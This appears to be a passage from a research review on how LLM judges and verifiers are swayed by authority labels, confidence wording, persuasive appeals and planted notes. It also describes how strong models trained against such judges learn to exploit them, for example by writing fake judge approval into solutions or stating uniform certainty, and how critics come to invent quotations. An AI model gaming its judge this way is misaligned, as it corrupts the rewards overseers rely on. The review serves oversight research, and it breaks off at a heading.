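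The sceptical instructions had led the Qwen judge to invent faults. In one case it rejected a correct program that both speakers had endorsed, claiming that a line would corrupt a list when an index was −1, although the line just above ruled that case out. An instruction to find a counterexample can therefore make a judge disagree without making it check the program. The researchers report only how the simpler prompt changed scores, so its effect on how often judges check is unknown.

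The task also seems to affect how judges fail, since shortcuts were common on code and inherited frames were common on puzzles. But no model judged both, so the difference may come from the models. Mathematics and code offer a better comparison because the same gpt-oss pairing was used for both. Debate beat consultancy by 6 points in mathematics but made no difference on code. Even in mathematics, the judge scored almost the same with a full debate (0.746) as with the answer alone (0.750), so the critic had mostly undone the damage from the strong model's defence.

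## Authority, confidence and persuasive wording as cues

A judge that reads a strong model's defence sees an argument, a confident tone and the authority of a more capable source at once. Elasky and colleagues showed that some judges accept more wrong answers after reading a defence, but could not tell from their experiments which of the three was responsible. Other researchers have tried to separate them by keeping the answer fixed and changing one cue around it.

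### Changing one cue at a time

Studies usually test a cue with a pair of prompts that differ only in that cue. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Below each pair they added a sentence about each response, for example that a human expert had written it. GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better response and gave a short reason. The researchers then swapped the two sentences and asked again.

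The verdict shift rate measures how much swapping the labels on two responses changes a judge's choice. Let *r*(*a*, *b*) be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first response when it carries label *a* and the second carries label *b*. The verdict shift rate is *r*(*a*, *b*) − *r*(*b*, *a*). A judge that ignored the labels would score zero, and one that always picked the response labeled *a* would score 100 points. GPT-4o picked the first explanation in 72 percent of pairs when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, but in only 42 percent after the labels were swapped, a shift of 30 points.

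This calculation gives the net change in verdicts, although the paper defines the rate as the proportion that flip. Verdicts that move away from the favoured label cancel those that move towards it, so a shift of 30 points could mean 30 flips in one direction, or 40 flips with 35 in one direction and 5 in the other. Small shifts may also be due to chance. Four flips can produce a shift of 4 points, and if each flip were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

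A judge may also give a different verdict when it gets exactly the same prompt again. Marioriyad and colleagues limited this by making the judges' output as deterministic as they could. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured it by sending every original prompt twice. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed when the cue was present, and called the difference the excess. For instance, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 12 of every 100 verdicts when the prompt included a sentence saying that most people preferred the worse response, and 9 of every 100 when the prompt was repeated unchanged, so the sentence accounts for only about 3.

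### Who supposedly wrote the answer

On the ELI5 explanations, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted 18 points towards a response labelled as an expert's over one labelled as from an unknown source. The shift was 7 points for a human label over an unknown one, and 4 points each for human over language model and language model over unknown. On the stories, the human label had an advantage over the language-model label of 16 points with GPT-4o and 22 with Gemini. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. The evidence for ranking experts first is thin, because they tested the expert label only with GPT-4o, only on explanations, and never against the human label.

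*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) repeated this design in a larger experiment, with six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives three of the verdict shifts on stories, in points.

| Judge | New over old | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
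| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

The labels with large effects on the judges were mostly ones that people might associate with quality. Gender and ethnicity labels produced only small shifts, in both directions.

It is therefore less obvious that a judge is wrong to follow the labels. An explanation of a scientific topic from 1950 is more likely to be out of date than one from 2025, and a judge that can't otherwise separate two explanations might sensibly use the date to decide. The labels were false, but the judge had no way of knowing this. This defence is weaker for fiction, where the date is a poor guide to quality, yet the average shift across all labels was larger on stories (23 points) than on explanations (18). Neither experiment counts a shifted verdict as right or wrong, so they show what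 moves a judge but not how often it accepts a bad answer.

Both papers also report a cue acknowledgement rate, the share of the judge's written reasons that mention the label. In the 2025 experiment, this rate was zero in every condition. GPT-4o preferred the response labelled as newer or more authoritative, but its written reasons cited the response's clarity or completeness.

The six-judge experiment has a few exceptions. When the judges compared explanations, the author's education appeared in 76 percent of Qwen3's reasons and 58 percent of Gemma's. For stories, it appeared in only 13 and 6.5 percent, even though Qwen3's shift on stories was the largest in the study. Claude 3 Haiku favoured newer stories by 71 points, but none of its reasons mentioned the date.

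A judge can also mention a label without relying on it much. When judging explanations, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its reasons, but the label shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. Someone using the reasons to identify which labels mattered would therefore have missed most of the real effects and reported one that was very small.

The prompt format may partly explain why the judges didn't mention the label more often. The prompt asked for the choice first and a brief reason second, so the judges probably made their choice before writing any explanation. A judge that reasons at length before its verdict might mention the label more often. In Lukassen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to explain its reasoning before choosing. In one example, it wrote that a claimed 90 percent majority did not change its assessment, and then chose the better response.

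Of these labels, the name of a more capable model is closest to what a weak judge sees in practice. Lukassen and colleagues tested this by replacing "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with model names. They gave the better response the name of an old model such as Llama-2-7B, and the worse one the name of a leading current model such as Claude Opus 5.5. Four of the five language-model judges from 2026 changed at most 2 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. The fifth, Claude Haiku 5.5, changed 6, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 10. The prompt told the judges not to favour particular names, which may have reduced the effect. Still, a strong model's reputation alone seems to affect recent judges' verdicts very little when they can read both answers.

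### A false note against the judge's own evidence

An assertion that the work is right or wrong has a much larger effect. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that decide whether an AI agent completed a task. These judges read a log of everything the agent did and can run code, query databases and open files to check the result. Separate test programs establish whether the agent succeeded, so it is possible, unlike in the experiments with author labels, to distinguish changes of verdict that correct an error from those that introduce one.

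Each judge assessed about 980 runs three times, and the majority decided its verdict on each run. It then assessed them three more times with a sentence added to its instructions saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The middle columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
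|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 62.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 67.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 62.8% |

Every judge lost some correct verdicts. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note but the least accurate with it, so its skill at judging did not make it resistant. Sonnet 4.6 looks the most robust, but it had produced the agent runs in two of the five datasets, and Brown and colleagues suspect that it favours its own work. Results also varied widely between tasks. Sonnet lost 3 percent of its correct verdicts on software bugs, where tests can settle the question, while Qwen3 lost 36 of 47 on one set of database tasks.

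All four judges gave up wrong verdicts more readily than correct ones, which suggests that their own findings still had some influence on their final verdicts. A judge that copied the note would have given up all of its correct verdicts.

Brown and colleagues had three models, one of them Opus 4.7, compare each harmful change with the same judge's assessment without the note. They classed 75 percent of Opus 4.7's harmful changes and 67 percent of Sonnet 4.6's as over-trust, where the judge investigates, states the right conclusion, and then reverses it to agree with the expert. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and correct and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and marked the run as a failure. Without the note, it had passed the same run with 99 percent confidence.

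So a judge can copy a claim even after checking it. The earlier sections mostly treated copying as a substitute for work that the judge finds hard or that training doesn't reward. Here the judge had already done the work and had the answer, so making checking easier would not have changed its verdict. The two open-weight judges, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, failed in more varied ways, including stopping early and inventing evidence.

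The Claude judges' harmful changes were more common in assessments that took more steps, though the correlations are weak (0.21 and 0.23) and difficult runs may take longer to assess. The open-weight judges' harmful changes were less common in assessments that took more steps.

The headline rates combine notes that the agent had failed with notes that it had succeeded. A strong model's claim about its own answer resembles a note of success. Notes of success led the four judges to accept between 12 and 28 percent of the failed runs that they had correctly rejected. Notes of failure were more effective on four of the five datasets, and the gap was largest on web research tasks, at 53 percent to 14 percent.

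In one of these false positives, the agent was asked to analyse a company database with about 300,000 employees, but instead built its own tables with 12 rows and analysed those. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, noticed the mismatch and rated the work 25 percent complete. With a note that the work met every requirement, the judge made 11 tool calls instead of 30 and never queried the real tables. It noticed that the agent seemed to have made up its own data, but called this a minor concern and rated the work at 95 percent.

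A one-line instruction to distrust any earlier review cut the share of correct verdicts that Sonnet 4.6 changed to wrong ones from 18 to 5 percent. It also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the model corrected from 30 to 12 percent. That loss is smaller than it looks, because only about a third of all corrections came from better investigation, and in many others the judge had deferred to a note that happened to be right.

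### The source and the certainty of a note

To find out which parts of the note mattered, Brown and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.6 failed runs and a list of seven or nine types of error, and asked which types each run contained. The added note said that the run contained all of them. They measured the percentage of previously unmarked types that the judge marked when the note was added, where 0 percent means the note had no effect and 100 percent means the judge agreed with it completely.

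| Supposed source of the note | Effect |
|---|---|
| Domain expert | 80% |
| Reviewer | 69% |
| No source given | 62% |
| Automated checker | 54% |
| Earlier AI judge | 38% |

Judging by this table, an unattributed assertion produces most of the effect, and an appeal to authority adds something to it. Attributing the assertion to another AI judge produced a smaller effect than giving no source. A differently worded note from a domain expert scored 65 percent instead of 80, so wording can matter about as much as the source. When the note was phrased as a request to verify the errors instead of an assertion that they were there, the effect fell to between 22 and 24 percent.

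The certainty of the wording had a similar influence. A note from an automated checker had an effect of 54 percent when it simply stated that the errors were present. Adding "definitely" raised this to 62 percent. Hedged wording changed it more, lowering it to 41 percent with "likely", 35 with "appearing to" and 22 with "possibly".

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark for testing how judges respond to epistemic markers, phrases that express how sure a writer is. All the judges tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for containing such phrases, and did so more heavily for uncertainty than for confidence. This happened both when judges graded single answers and when they compared two.

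If these results hold more widely, a strong model gains little by telling the judge that it is certain and loses more by admitting that it isn't. The earlier finding that reward models prefer a response with a high confidence score to the same response with a low one is consistent with this, since either a reward for confidence or a penalty for doubt could produce that preference.

A judge's penalty for hedging can make its verdicts better or worse. As with stated confidence, the penalty can help if the strong model hedges mainly when it is wrong. It does harm when hedging makes a correct answer lose to an assertive wrong one. A fixed penalty can do this only if the judge would otherwise have rated the two answers almost equally. To measure the harm, an experiment would have to compare the judge's verdicts on such pairs with and without the hedges.

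### Persuasive wording, and cues that backfire

Wrong solutions to mathematics problems provide a cleaner test of wording, because no amount of rhetoric can make them correct. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive language to such solutions and left the mathematics alone. They drew on Aristotle's account of rhetoric to define seven kinds of appeal:

- majority, that other people agree;
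- consistency, which in the study of persuasion means a person's wish to stand by earlier commitments;
- flattery;
- reciprocity, the sense that one favour deserves another;
- pity;
- authority;
- identity, a sense of belonging to the same group.

Across six mathematics benchmarks, persuasive appeals raised judges' scores for wrong solutions by up to 8 percent on average. Appeals to consistency distorted the scores most, ahead of appeals to authority. Combining several kinds of appeal increased the effect, and prompts designed to counter the persuasion did not eliminate it. The appeals also swayed judges that compared two solutions.

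An 8 percent rise is modest for a single verdict. A solution that would have scored 5 out of 10 gets 5.4, which matters only if the pass mark lies between the two scores. The rise could matter more where the score is used directly as a reward, since even a small gain, if consistent, rewards the model for writing that way.

Some of these tactics seem to influence newer judges less, and several cues now make them less likely to choose a response. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models released in 2026 as judges: two Claude models (Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each judge compared two responses, one known to be better, and the researchers added a cue to one response or to the prompt. The table gives the change, in points, in how often the judges chose the response that the cue described or appeared in.

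| Cue | On the worse response | On the better response |
|---|---|---|
| Most people supposedly prefer it | +1 to +9 | not tested |
| Name of a leading model | −3 to +10 | not tested |
| Invented citation | −14 to −36 | −32 to −39 |
| Emotional tone | −1 to −4 | −55 to −77 |
| Padding | −1 to −4 | −10 to −19 |

Judges favored the answer with the claimed majority, but only slightly. The claim changed between 1 and 6 verdicts in 100 beyond those expected by chance. None of the five judges met the researchers' standard for a bias, which requires strong evidence that the cue changes more than 5 verdicts in 100.

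All five newer judges were less likely to choose a response with invented citations. GPT-4o had already reacted the same way, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had chosen a worse response 12 points more often when that response included a citation. A model that adds references to impress the judge could now make the judge less likely to choose its answer.

Whether a repellent cue makes a judge look better or worse depends on which response contains it. The typical 2026 judge's accuracy rose from 67 to 89 percent when the citation was on the worse response and fell to 31 percent when it was on the better one. An experiment that put citations only on worse responses would have made them appear to improve accuracy. Emotional tone on worse responses produced only small changes because the judges hardly ever chose those responses to begin with.

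These numbers do not measure how often judges accept wrong answers. In the tests of tone and padding, both responses reached the correct answer and differed only in clarity and coherence, so a judge that avoided the emotional one may have reacted to a real loss of clarity. Some of the citations were absurd. One credited Nelson Mandela with a reflection on young birds leaving the nest, from a supposed 1994 interview, and a judge is hardly wrong to distrust a response that contains it. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations could show whether judges are wrong to avoid responses that cite sources.

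Placement may help explain why 2026 judges distrust a scholarly citation while judges of the same generation give up verified conclusions to an anonymous expert. The citation was in the answer under review, while the expert's note was in the judge's instructions. When Brown and colleagues moved the note into the agent's log, its effect fell by roughly half. A strong model can usually write only in its own answer, so the smaller effect is a better guide to how a judge will treat its claims.

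### When judges overrule what they are given

Judges don't always defer to a reference answer, even when instructed to. Many developers give a judge a reference answer and ask it only whether the answer under review matches. If an experimenter swaps in a reference that names the wrong person or place, a judge that follows instructions should mark the true answer as wrong and a false answer that matches the reference as right. But judges grade much less reliably when the reference contradicts what they learned in training. They tend to rely on that knowledge instead, and the usual changes to the prompt don't prevent this.

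A judge that overrules a reference answer relies on facts it can recall easily and may be very confident about. It has no such facts to rely on when it checks a long proof or an unfamiliar program, so its own view starts out weaker and a confident assertion can more easily outweigh it. Deferring to the assertion would then be reasonable, under the rule that a check should overturn a claim only when the check is more reliable than the claim.

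Lukassen and colleagues' results give some support for this. They tested typed decision models, a recent kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Across most cues, these judges changed 30 percent of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 percent of those above 0.9, so outside information mostly changed close decisions. Brown and colleagues' results fit less well, because the judge that had counted all 200 customer records was not facing a close decision.

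### From planted cues to a strong model's claims

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers planted a cue that was deliberately uninformative or misleading. Author labels appeared on each response equally often. The expert's note always contradicted the judge, so it was right only when the judge had been wrong, which happened in 24 to 29 percent of runs. A strong model's claims, by contrast, are right most of the time.

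Giving way to a source that is usually right could raise a judge's accuracy. Suppose a source is right on 90 percent of the runs, independently of the judge, and Opus 4.7 gives way to it as often as it gave way to the expert. In every 100 runs, it would lose about 3 correct verdicts and correct about 14 wrong ones, so its accuracy would rise from 76 to 87 percent. The same behaviour lowered its accuracy by 14 points when the notes were mostly false. Training on a strong model's claims would therefore reward giving way, even though the judge would still abandon 38 percent of its correct verdicts when the claim was wrong.

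The experiments also don't show why judges readily defer to authority. A judge may have learned from ordinary text that experts are usually right, or developers may have strengthened the habit when they trained the judge to be agreeable to users. Marioriyad and colleagues leave the influence of training data and fine-tuning to future work.

Developers make most typed decision models by fine-tuning an ordinary language model, so comparing one with its base model is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. When told that a majority preferred the worse response, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while two typed decision models built on it, Perplexity Decider and Clef, changed 26 and 27. This suggests that training a model to output verdicts can make it more susceptible to such claims. However, the fine-tuned judges also had to answer without first writing an explanation,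 and they received the prompt in a different form. Lukassen and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

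## What happens when the strong model is trained against such a judge

Training a strong model with a judge's verdicts as the reward changes how the model writes its claims if the judge responds to them. In the earlier confidence example, the judge accepts the 500 answers stated with 96 percent confidence, 20 of which are wrong, and rejects the 100 stated with 60 percent confidence, 40 of which are wrong.

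During reinforcement learning, the strong model usually states 60 percent confidence in its answers to the 100 doubtful questions and receives no reward. Occasionally it states 96 percent and receives the full reward, whether or not the answer is right. Training makes that wording more common, until the model states 96 percent on every question and the judge accepts all 600 answers. The reward rises from 83 to 100 percent, although the model gives the same answers as before.

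The judge's plain accuracy also rises, from 87 to 90 percent, because most of the answers it used to reject were right. But its false positive rate rises from 33 to 100 percent, and its balanced accuracy falls from 78 to 50 percent. The strong model's stated confidence no longer depends on whether its answer is right, so the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Because the judge now accepts every answer, its plain accuracy equals the strong model's and falls if the strong model gets worse.

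### What the reward pays for

Youden's *J*, the gap between a judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, is also the average reward the strong model gains by replacing a wrong answer with a right one. For the checking judge in the 90/70 example, *J* is 0.4, so solving ten more questions in every hundred would raise the average reward by 0.04. A phrase that got the judge to accept five more answers in every hundred, whether or not they were right, would raise it by 0.05 and is probably much easier to learn.

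A judge that accepts every claim has a *J* of zero. It gives right and wrong answers the same reward, so it doesn't train the strong model to be accurate. Under GRPO, identical rewards produce no update, so any other term in the reward determines what the model learns. With a small penalty on length, for example, a quick guess gets a higher reward than a careful solution. The judge doesn't train the model to be persuasive either, because it already accepts every claim. Training rewards persuasion when the judge rejects some answers that it would accept if they were worded differently.

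The claim can also become less reliable when developers move the strong model to harder tasks. Suppose the model's reliability drops from 90 to 60 percent on those tasks, while the judge's own checking remains 70 percent reliable. A judge that copies the claim gets 60 percent of verdicts right, below the 70 percent it could reach by checking. Conflict cases rise from 10 to 40 in every 100 questions, and the copying judge gets all of them wrong.

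A judge that had learned the best possible rule on the original questions would do no better, because that rule sides with the claim even when the check disagrees. On the harder tasks, the odds should start at 3 to 2 in favor of the claim, and a disagreeing check should shift them to 9 to 14, against it. The judge can't learn this without labels from the harder tasks.

### Rising acceptance without rising accuracy

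Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school math problems. The model went from accepting 72 percent of its answers to accepting 94 percent, while its accuracy stayed near 20 percent. Before training, it accepted right answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Training reduced that gap to 6 points, close to the zero gap of a judge that accepts everything. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the known answers, acceptance didn't inflate and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

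Accuracy was this low because Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. When the model could reason at length, it made far fewer errors for training to disguise, and the acceptance rate exceeded accuracy by only about 9 points on one test. The model also judged its own answers, so there was no difference in ability between the judge and the model being trained.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used separate frozen judges. Two small Qwen models wrote solutions to the same kind of problem, and the judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. The table gives results for the smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter model, which solved 33 percent of the test problems before training.

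| Frozen judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Model's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% |

When Wang rewarded this model with the true labels, its accuracy ended at 32 percent, so the flat result with the 7B judge may reflect the limits of a small model and a short training run. Those limits can't explain the collapse with the weaker judges. Across all 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training accepted fewer wrong answers by the end. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, and the exception solved about as many problems as its model did, so a judge can fail badly even when it isn't weaker than the model it judges.

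Even the best judge accepted some plain mistakes. In one solution, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge scored the solution 0.82 out of 1. It should have been able to do that sum, so it probably didn't check the addition.

### A weaker judge, with and without a critic

In their 2026 debate-training experiment, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a judge that really was weaker. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. The judge could solve about 66 percent of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon overtook it. In the baseline, the judge read the question and the model's visible solution, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right.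 The reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers used the known answers only for measurement.

During training, the baseline's reward rose while the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined. A developer without known answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop training.

The model had learned to write the judge's approval into its own solutions. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its responses contained commentary written as if by the judge or an imagined critic, and by 60 percent nearly all did. One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch, given that letter 8 of 9 was already typed. The model assumed that letter 9 would always be the first one typed after lunch, although it might already have been typed or might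 arrive later. It then added that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would find the logic clean. Although the judge had been prompted to ignore persuasive language, it repeated the model's reasoning, including the assumption, and accepted the wrong answer.

The judge's written assessments also shrank during training, from about 3,000 words to 500, and became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so the solutions it was reading must have caused the difference. The strong model had learned to write solutions that led the same judge to check less, which means a judge can start copying during training without being trained itself. The commentary may not be the only cause, because the model also took more mathematical shortcuts and used a more authoritative tone. Deleting the commentary from a sample of solutions and having the judge assess them again would show how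 much it contributed.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, played by the same model as the solver and rewarded with the share of the votes the solver lost. The judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the known answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic recovered about 45 percent of the gap.

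The difference in peak accuracy is only 2 points. The researchers estimate a 99.9 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. The longer stability matters more to a developer, but debate training used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A baseline trained that slowly might also have taken longer to exploit the judge.

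Two other changes to the baseline made things worse. Asking the model to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led the model to exploit the judge faster. Such a judge can't accept both solutions, but it can still choose the one that is better presented.

### The critic exploits the judge too

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic came to write much longer remarks and won on almost every question, including those the solver had got right. The solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, which stopped the collapse but can leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error. They expect players trained with debate to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

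Even with the limits, the critic often relied on emphasis. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary of the transcripts, it used bold type and capitals and insisted that the judge must reject the solution because of a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. It also raised genuine objections, such as pointing out a skipped step. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because its reward came only from rejections.

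The worst behaviour appeared when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then regularly invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, even though those replies were also full of capital letters and accusations.

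A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss also used mathematics problems and a weaker judge. The critic learned to exploit the judge by denouncing every solution in strong language, sometimes after first agreeing with it. The judge rejected more and more correct answers, but the solver's accuracy still rose.

This is possible because the solver learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. A judge that accepts 10 percent of right answers and 2 percent of wrong ones is poor, but a right answer is still five times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward. Kenton and colleagues add that the solver in that experiment had nearly mastered its problems at the start and that the experimenters had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or pieces of text. Accuracy may therefore have had more room to recover than it would on problems the solver couldn't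 already do.

Training against human judges carries a similar risk. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, cited by Kenton and colleagues) showed that training on human feedback can reward answers that are convincing but wrong.

### Which of the judge's errors reach new questions

A judge's errors would do limited harm if they affected only the questions used in training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs to study whether they also affect other questions. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

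Rewarding individual wrong answers mostly affected the model's answers to those same questions. Yue and Vance showed this with a grader that accepted a fixed but arbitrary 35 percent of wrong answers. After the model was trained against it, the grader accepted 83 to 85 percent of the model's wrong answers on the training questions, because the model had memorised which ones were rewarded. On new questions the grader accepted 35 to 36 percent, which is what chance would give.

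Doubts about a whole kind of question did spread to questions outside the training set. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training against this judge, the model refused to name 98 percent of the 187 such capitals that it had known before and that had not appeared in training. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94 percent of those it had refused, so it had not forgotten them.

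In another test, they changed only those 12 verdicts in the reward by hand. The refusal rate for unseen former-state capitals was 5 percent when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90 percent when it rejected them all. The loss was barely visible in overall accuracy or the overall share of refusals. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it either, because all five had the same doubt.

The form of an answer also carried over. In all eight runs, training against a grader that rewarded long answers led to long answers on new questions. A reward for sounding certain would probably spread in the same way, since the strong model can sound certain in any answer, just as it can make any answer long. Yue and Vance didn't test this, because their judges saw only a question and a short answer, with no argument or stated confidence.

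Kenton and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they cut the training data to a fifth, the gap between the reward on training problems and the reward on new ones widened a lot if the reward came from the known answers, and far less if it came from the judge. They conclude that convincing a judge generalises more easily than solving mathematics problems, probably because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question. A few training questions on which persuasion raises the reward could therefore affect the model's answers to every question.

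### Whether retraining the judge repairs it

Retraining the judge on correct labels for the strong model's latest answers would fix the simplest failures. If the strong model now states 96 percent on everything, the judge learns to ignore that number because it is uninformative. If the strong model's claim has become only 60 percent reliable, the judge learns to follow its own check instead. Further training can then lead the strong model to exploit another cue, so one round of retraining may not be enough.

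A judge that was trained well beforehand can still be exploited once the strong model is trained against it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) studied a trained verifier that had scored well on a fixed test set. After about 450 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts. The model being trained had learned to submit meaningless text that the verifier accepted, and training eventually collapsed. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) deliberately planted exploits in the starting models. They found that those models exploited a fine-tuned verifier more often than the less accurate model it came from.

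*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the judge, a reward model, throughout training. At each step, the reward model scores the strong model's responses to mathematics problems, and the strong model learns from the scores. A program then picks a response whose final answer matches the known one, and another language model rewrites that response to end in a wrong answer. The reward model learns to score the original above the rewritten version. The program misses many correct responses, but 96 percent of those it accepted in a preliminary test were correct, so it is a good source of positive examples.

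Hong and colleagues report that this reduced exploitation of the reward model and raised one small model's average accuracy by 0.54 percent. But the wrong answers come from a second model that alters correct solutions, so they may not resemble the errors that the strong model has learned to get past the judge. Xu and Gao's classifier was much better at finding planted errors than natural ones, and a judge retrained on altered solutions could have the same limitation. The reward model also reads the known answer, which makes its task much easier than judging without it.

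*$V_1$* (2026) trains a single model both to solve problems and to verify solutions, using the solutions it has just written and labels based on known answers. This keeps the verifier's training data current and includes the strong model's actual errors. But it also gives the model a new way to earn reward without improving, by writing wrong solutions that are very easy to spot and then rejecting them as the verifier. To prevent this, the method trains the verifier only on pairs that include at least one correct solution.

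Both methods need known answers, and a judge would hardly be needed if every task had them. Updating the judge can fail when the labels come from the models themselves. For example, Chen and Pan's image judge recovered less after each update on its own labels. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a strong model and a judge that adapt to each other may settle into a new, less visible form of exploitation, and that outside human data remains necessary.

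Training against the judge can also spoil the labels used to retrain it. Once those labels repeat more than half of the strong model's errors, they reward copying the strong model's claims over checking them. In Zhou's experiment, a Llama model that had played no part in training accepted 48 percent of the wrong answers before training and 57 percent afterwards. Labels from this model would therefore have rewarded checking before training but copying afterwards.

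Human experts may catch more of these errors, but they would have to grade many answers to find them. If the strong model is right 95 percent of the time, experts must grade about 2,000 answers to collect 100 wrong ones, and they have to repeat the work as the model changes. The judge can't narrow the search by flagging suspicious answers, because the errors most useful for training it are the ones it accepts. Labels are scarcest on the hardest tasks, where experts may need hours to grade each answer or may be unable to grade it at all.

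## How to detect copying and how to train a judge to check

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it copies the strong model's claims, so a developer has to look at the conflict cases separately or manipulate those claims.

The test cases should come from the current version of the strong model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, concludes that a verifier's accuracy before training poorly predicts its robustness during training, because the verifier's errors change as the model improves.

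### Conflict cases and a claim-only baseline

The most direct test is the judge's accuracy on conflict cases, where the claim is wrong and a copying judge scores zero. But a judge that always votes against the claim scores 100 percent, so the developer also has to measure its accuracy where the claim is right. A low score on conflict cases doesn't prove copying, since even a judge that weighs the evidence perfectly scores zero in the 90/70 example. The strong model also tends to make its errors on hard questions, so the developer should compare the judge with a blind one that answers the same questions without seeing the claims.

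Xu and Gao use a general version of this test, which they call residual accuracy: the judge's accuracy on the cases that a predictor seeing only a cue gets wrong. If *G* is the share of all cases that only the judge gets right, and *L* the share that only the predictor gets right, the judge's overall accuracy minus the predictor's is *G* − *L*. In the 90/70 example, *G* is 7 percent and *L* is 27 percent for a judge that follows its own check, so it scores 20 points below a predictor that repeats the claim.

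*G* and *L* can both be large even when the difference between them is small. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1 located 82 of 163 failures, and so did a simple classifier that read one turn of a log at a time, but only 36 of the failures they located were the same, so GPT-4.1 was doing something the classifier couldn't. The measure is of little use when the cue is almost perfect. In the household logs described earlier, the rule based on where the reasoning stops was wrong on only one run, so there was only one case to test.

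The predictor that repeats the claim is a useful baseline because its score is what a judge could get by copying. Its input is the stated answer and confidence, without the question or the reasoning. Like the hypothesis-only classifiers, it can show that a cue predicts the label, but not that the judge uses the cue.

When the judge grades single answers, this baseline accepts nearly everything, so its score depends on the metric. Xu and Gao found a similar case in a benchmark that asks which agents in a conversation made mistakes. On a metric that gives partial credit, naming every agent scored 49.2 percent, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0 percent. When they counted only exactly correct sets of agents, naming every agent scored 1.5 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 percent.

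### Removing the claim

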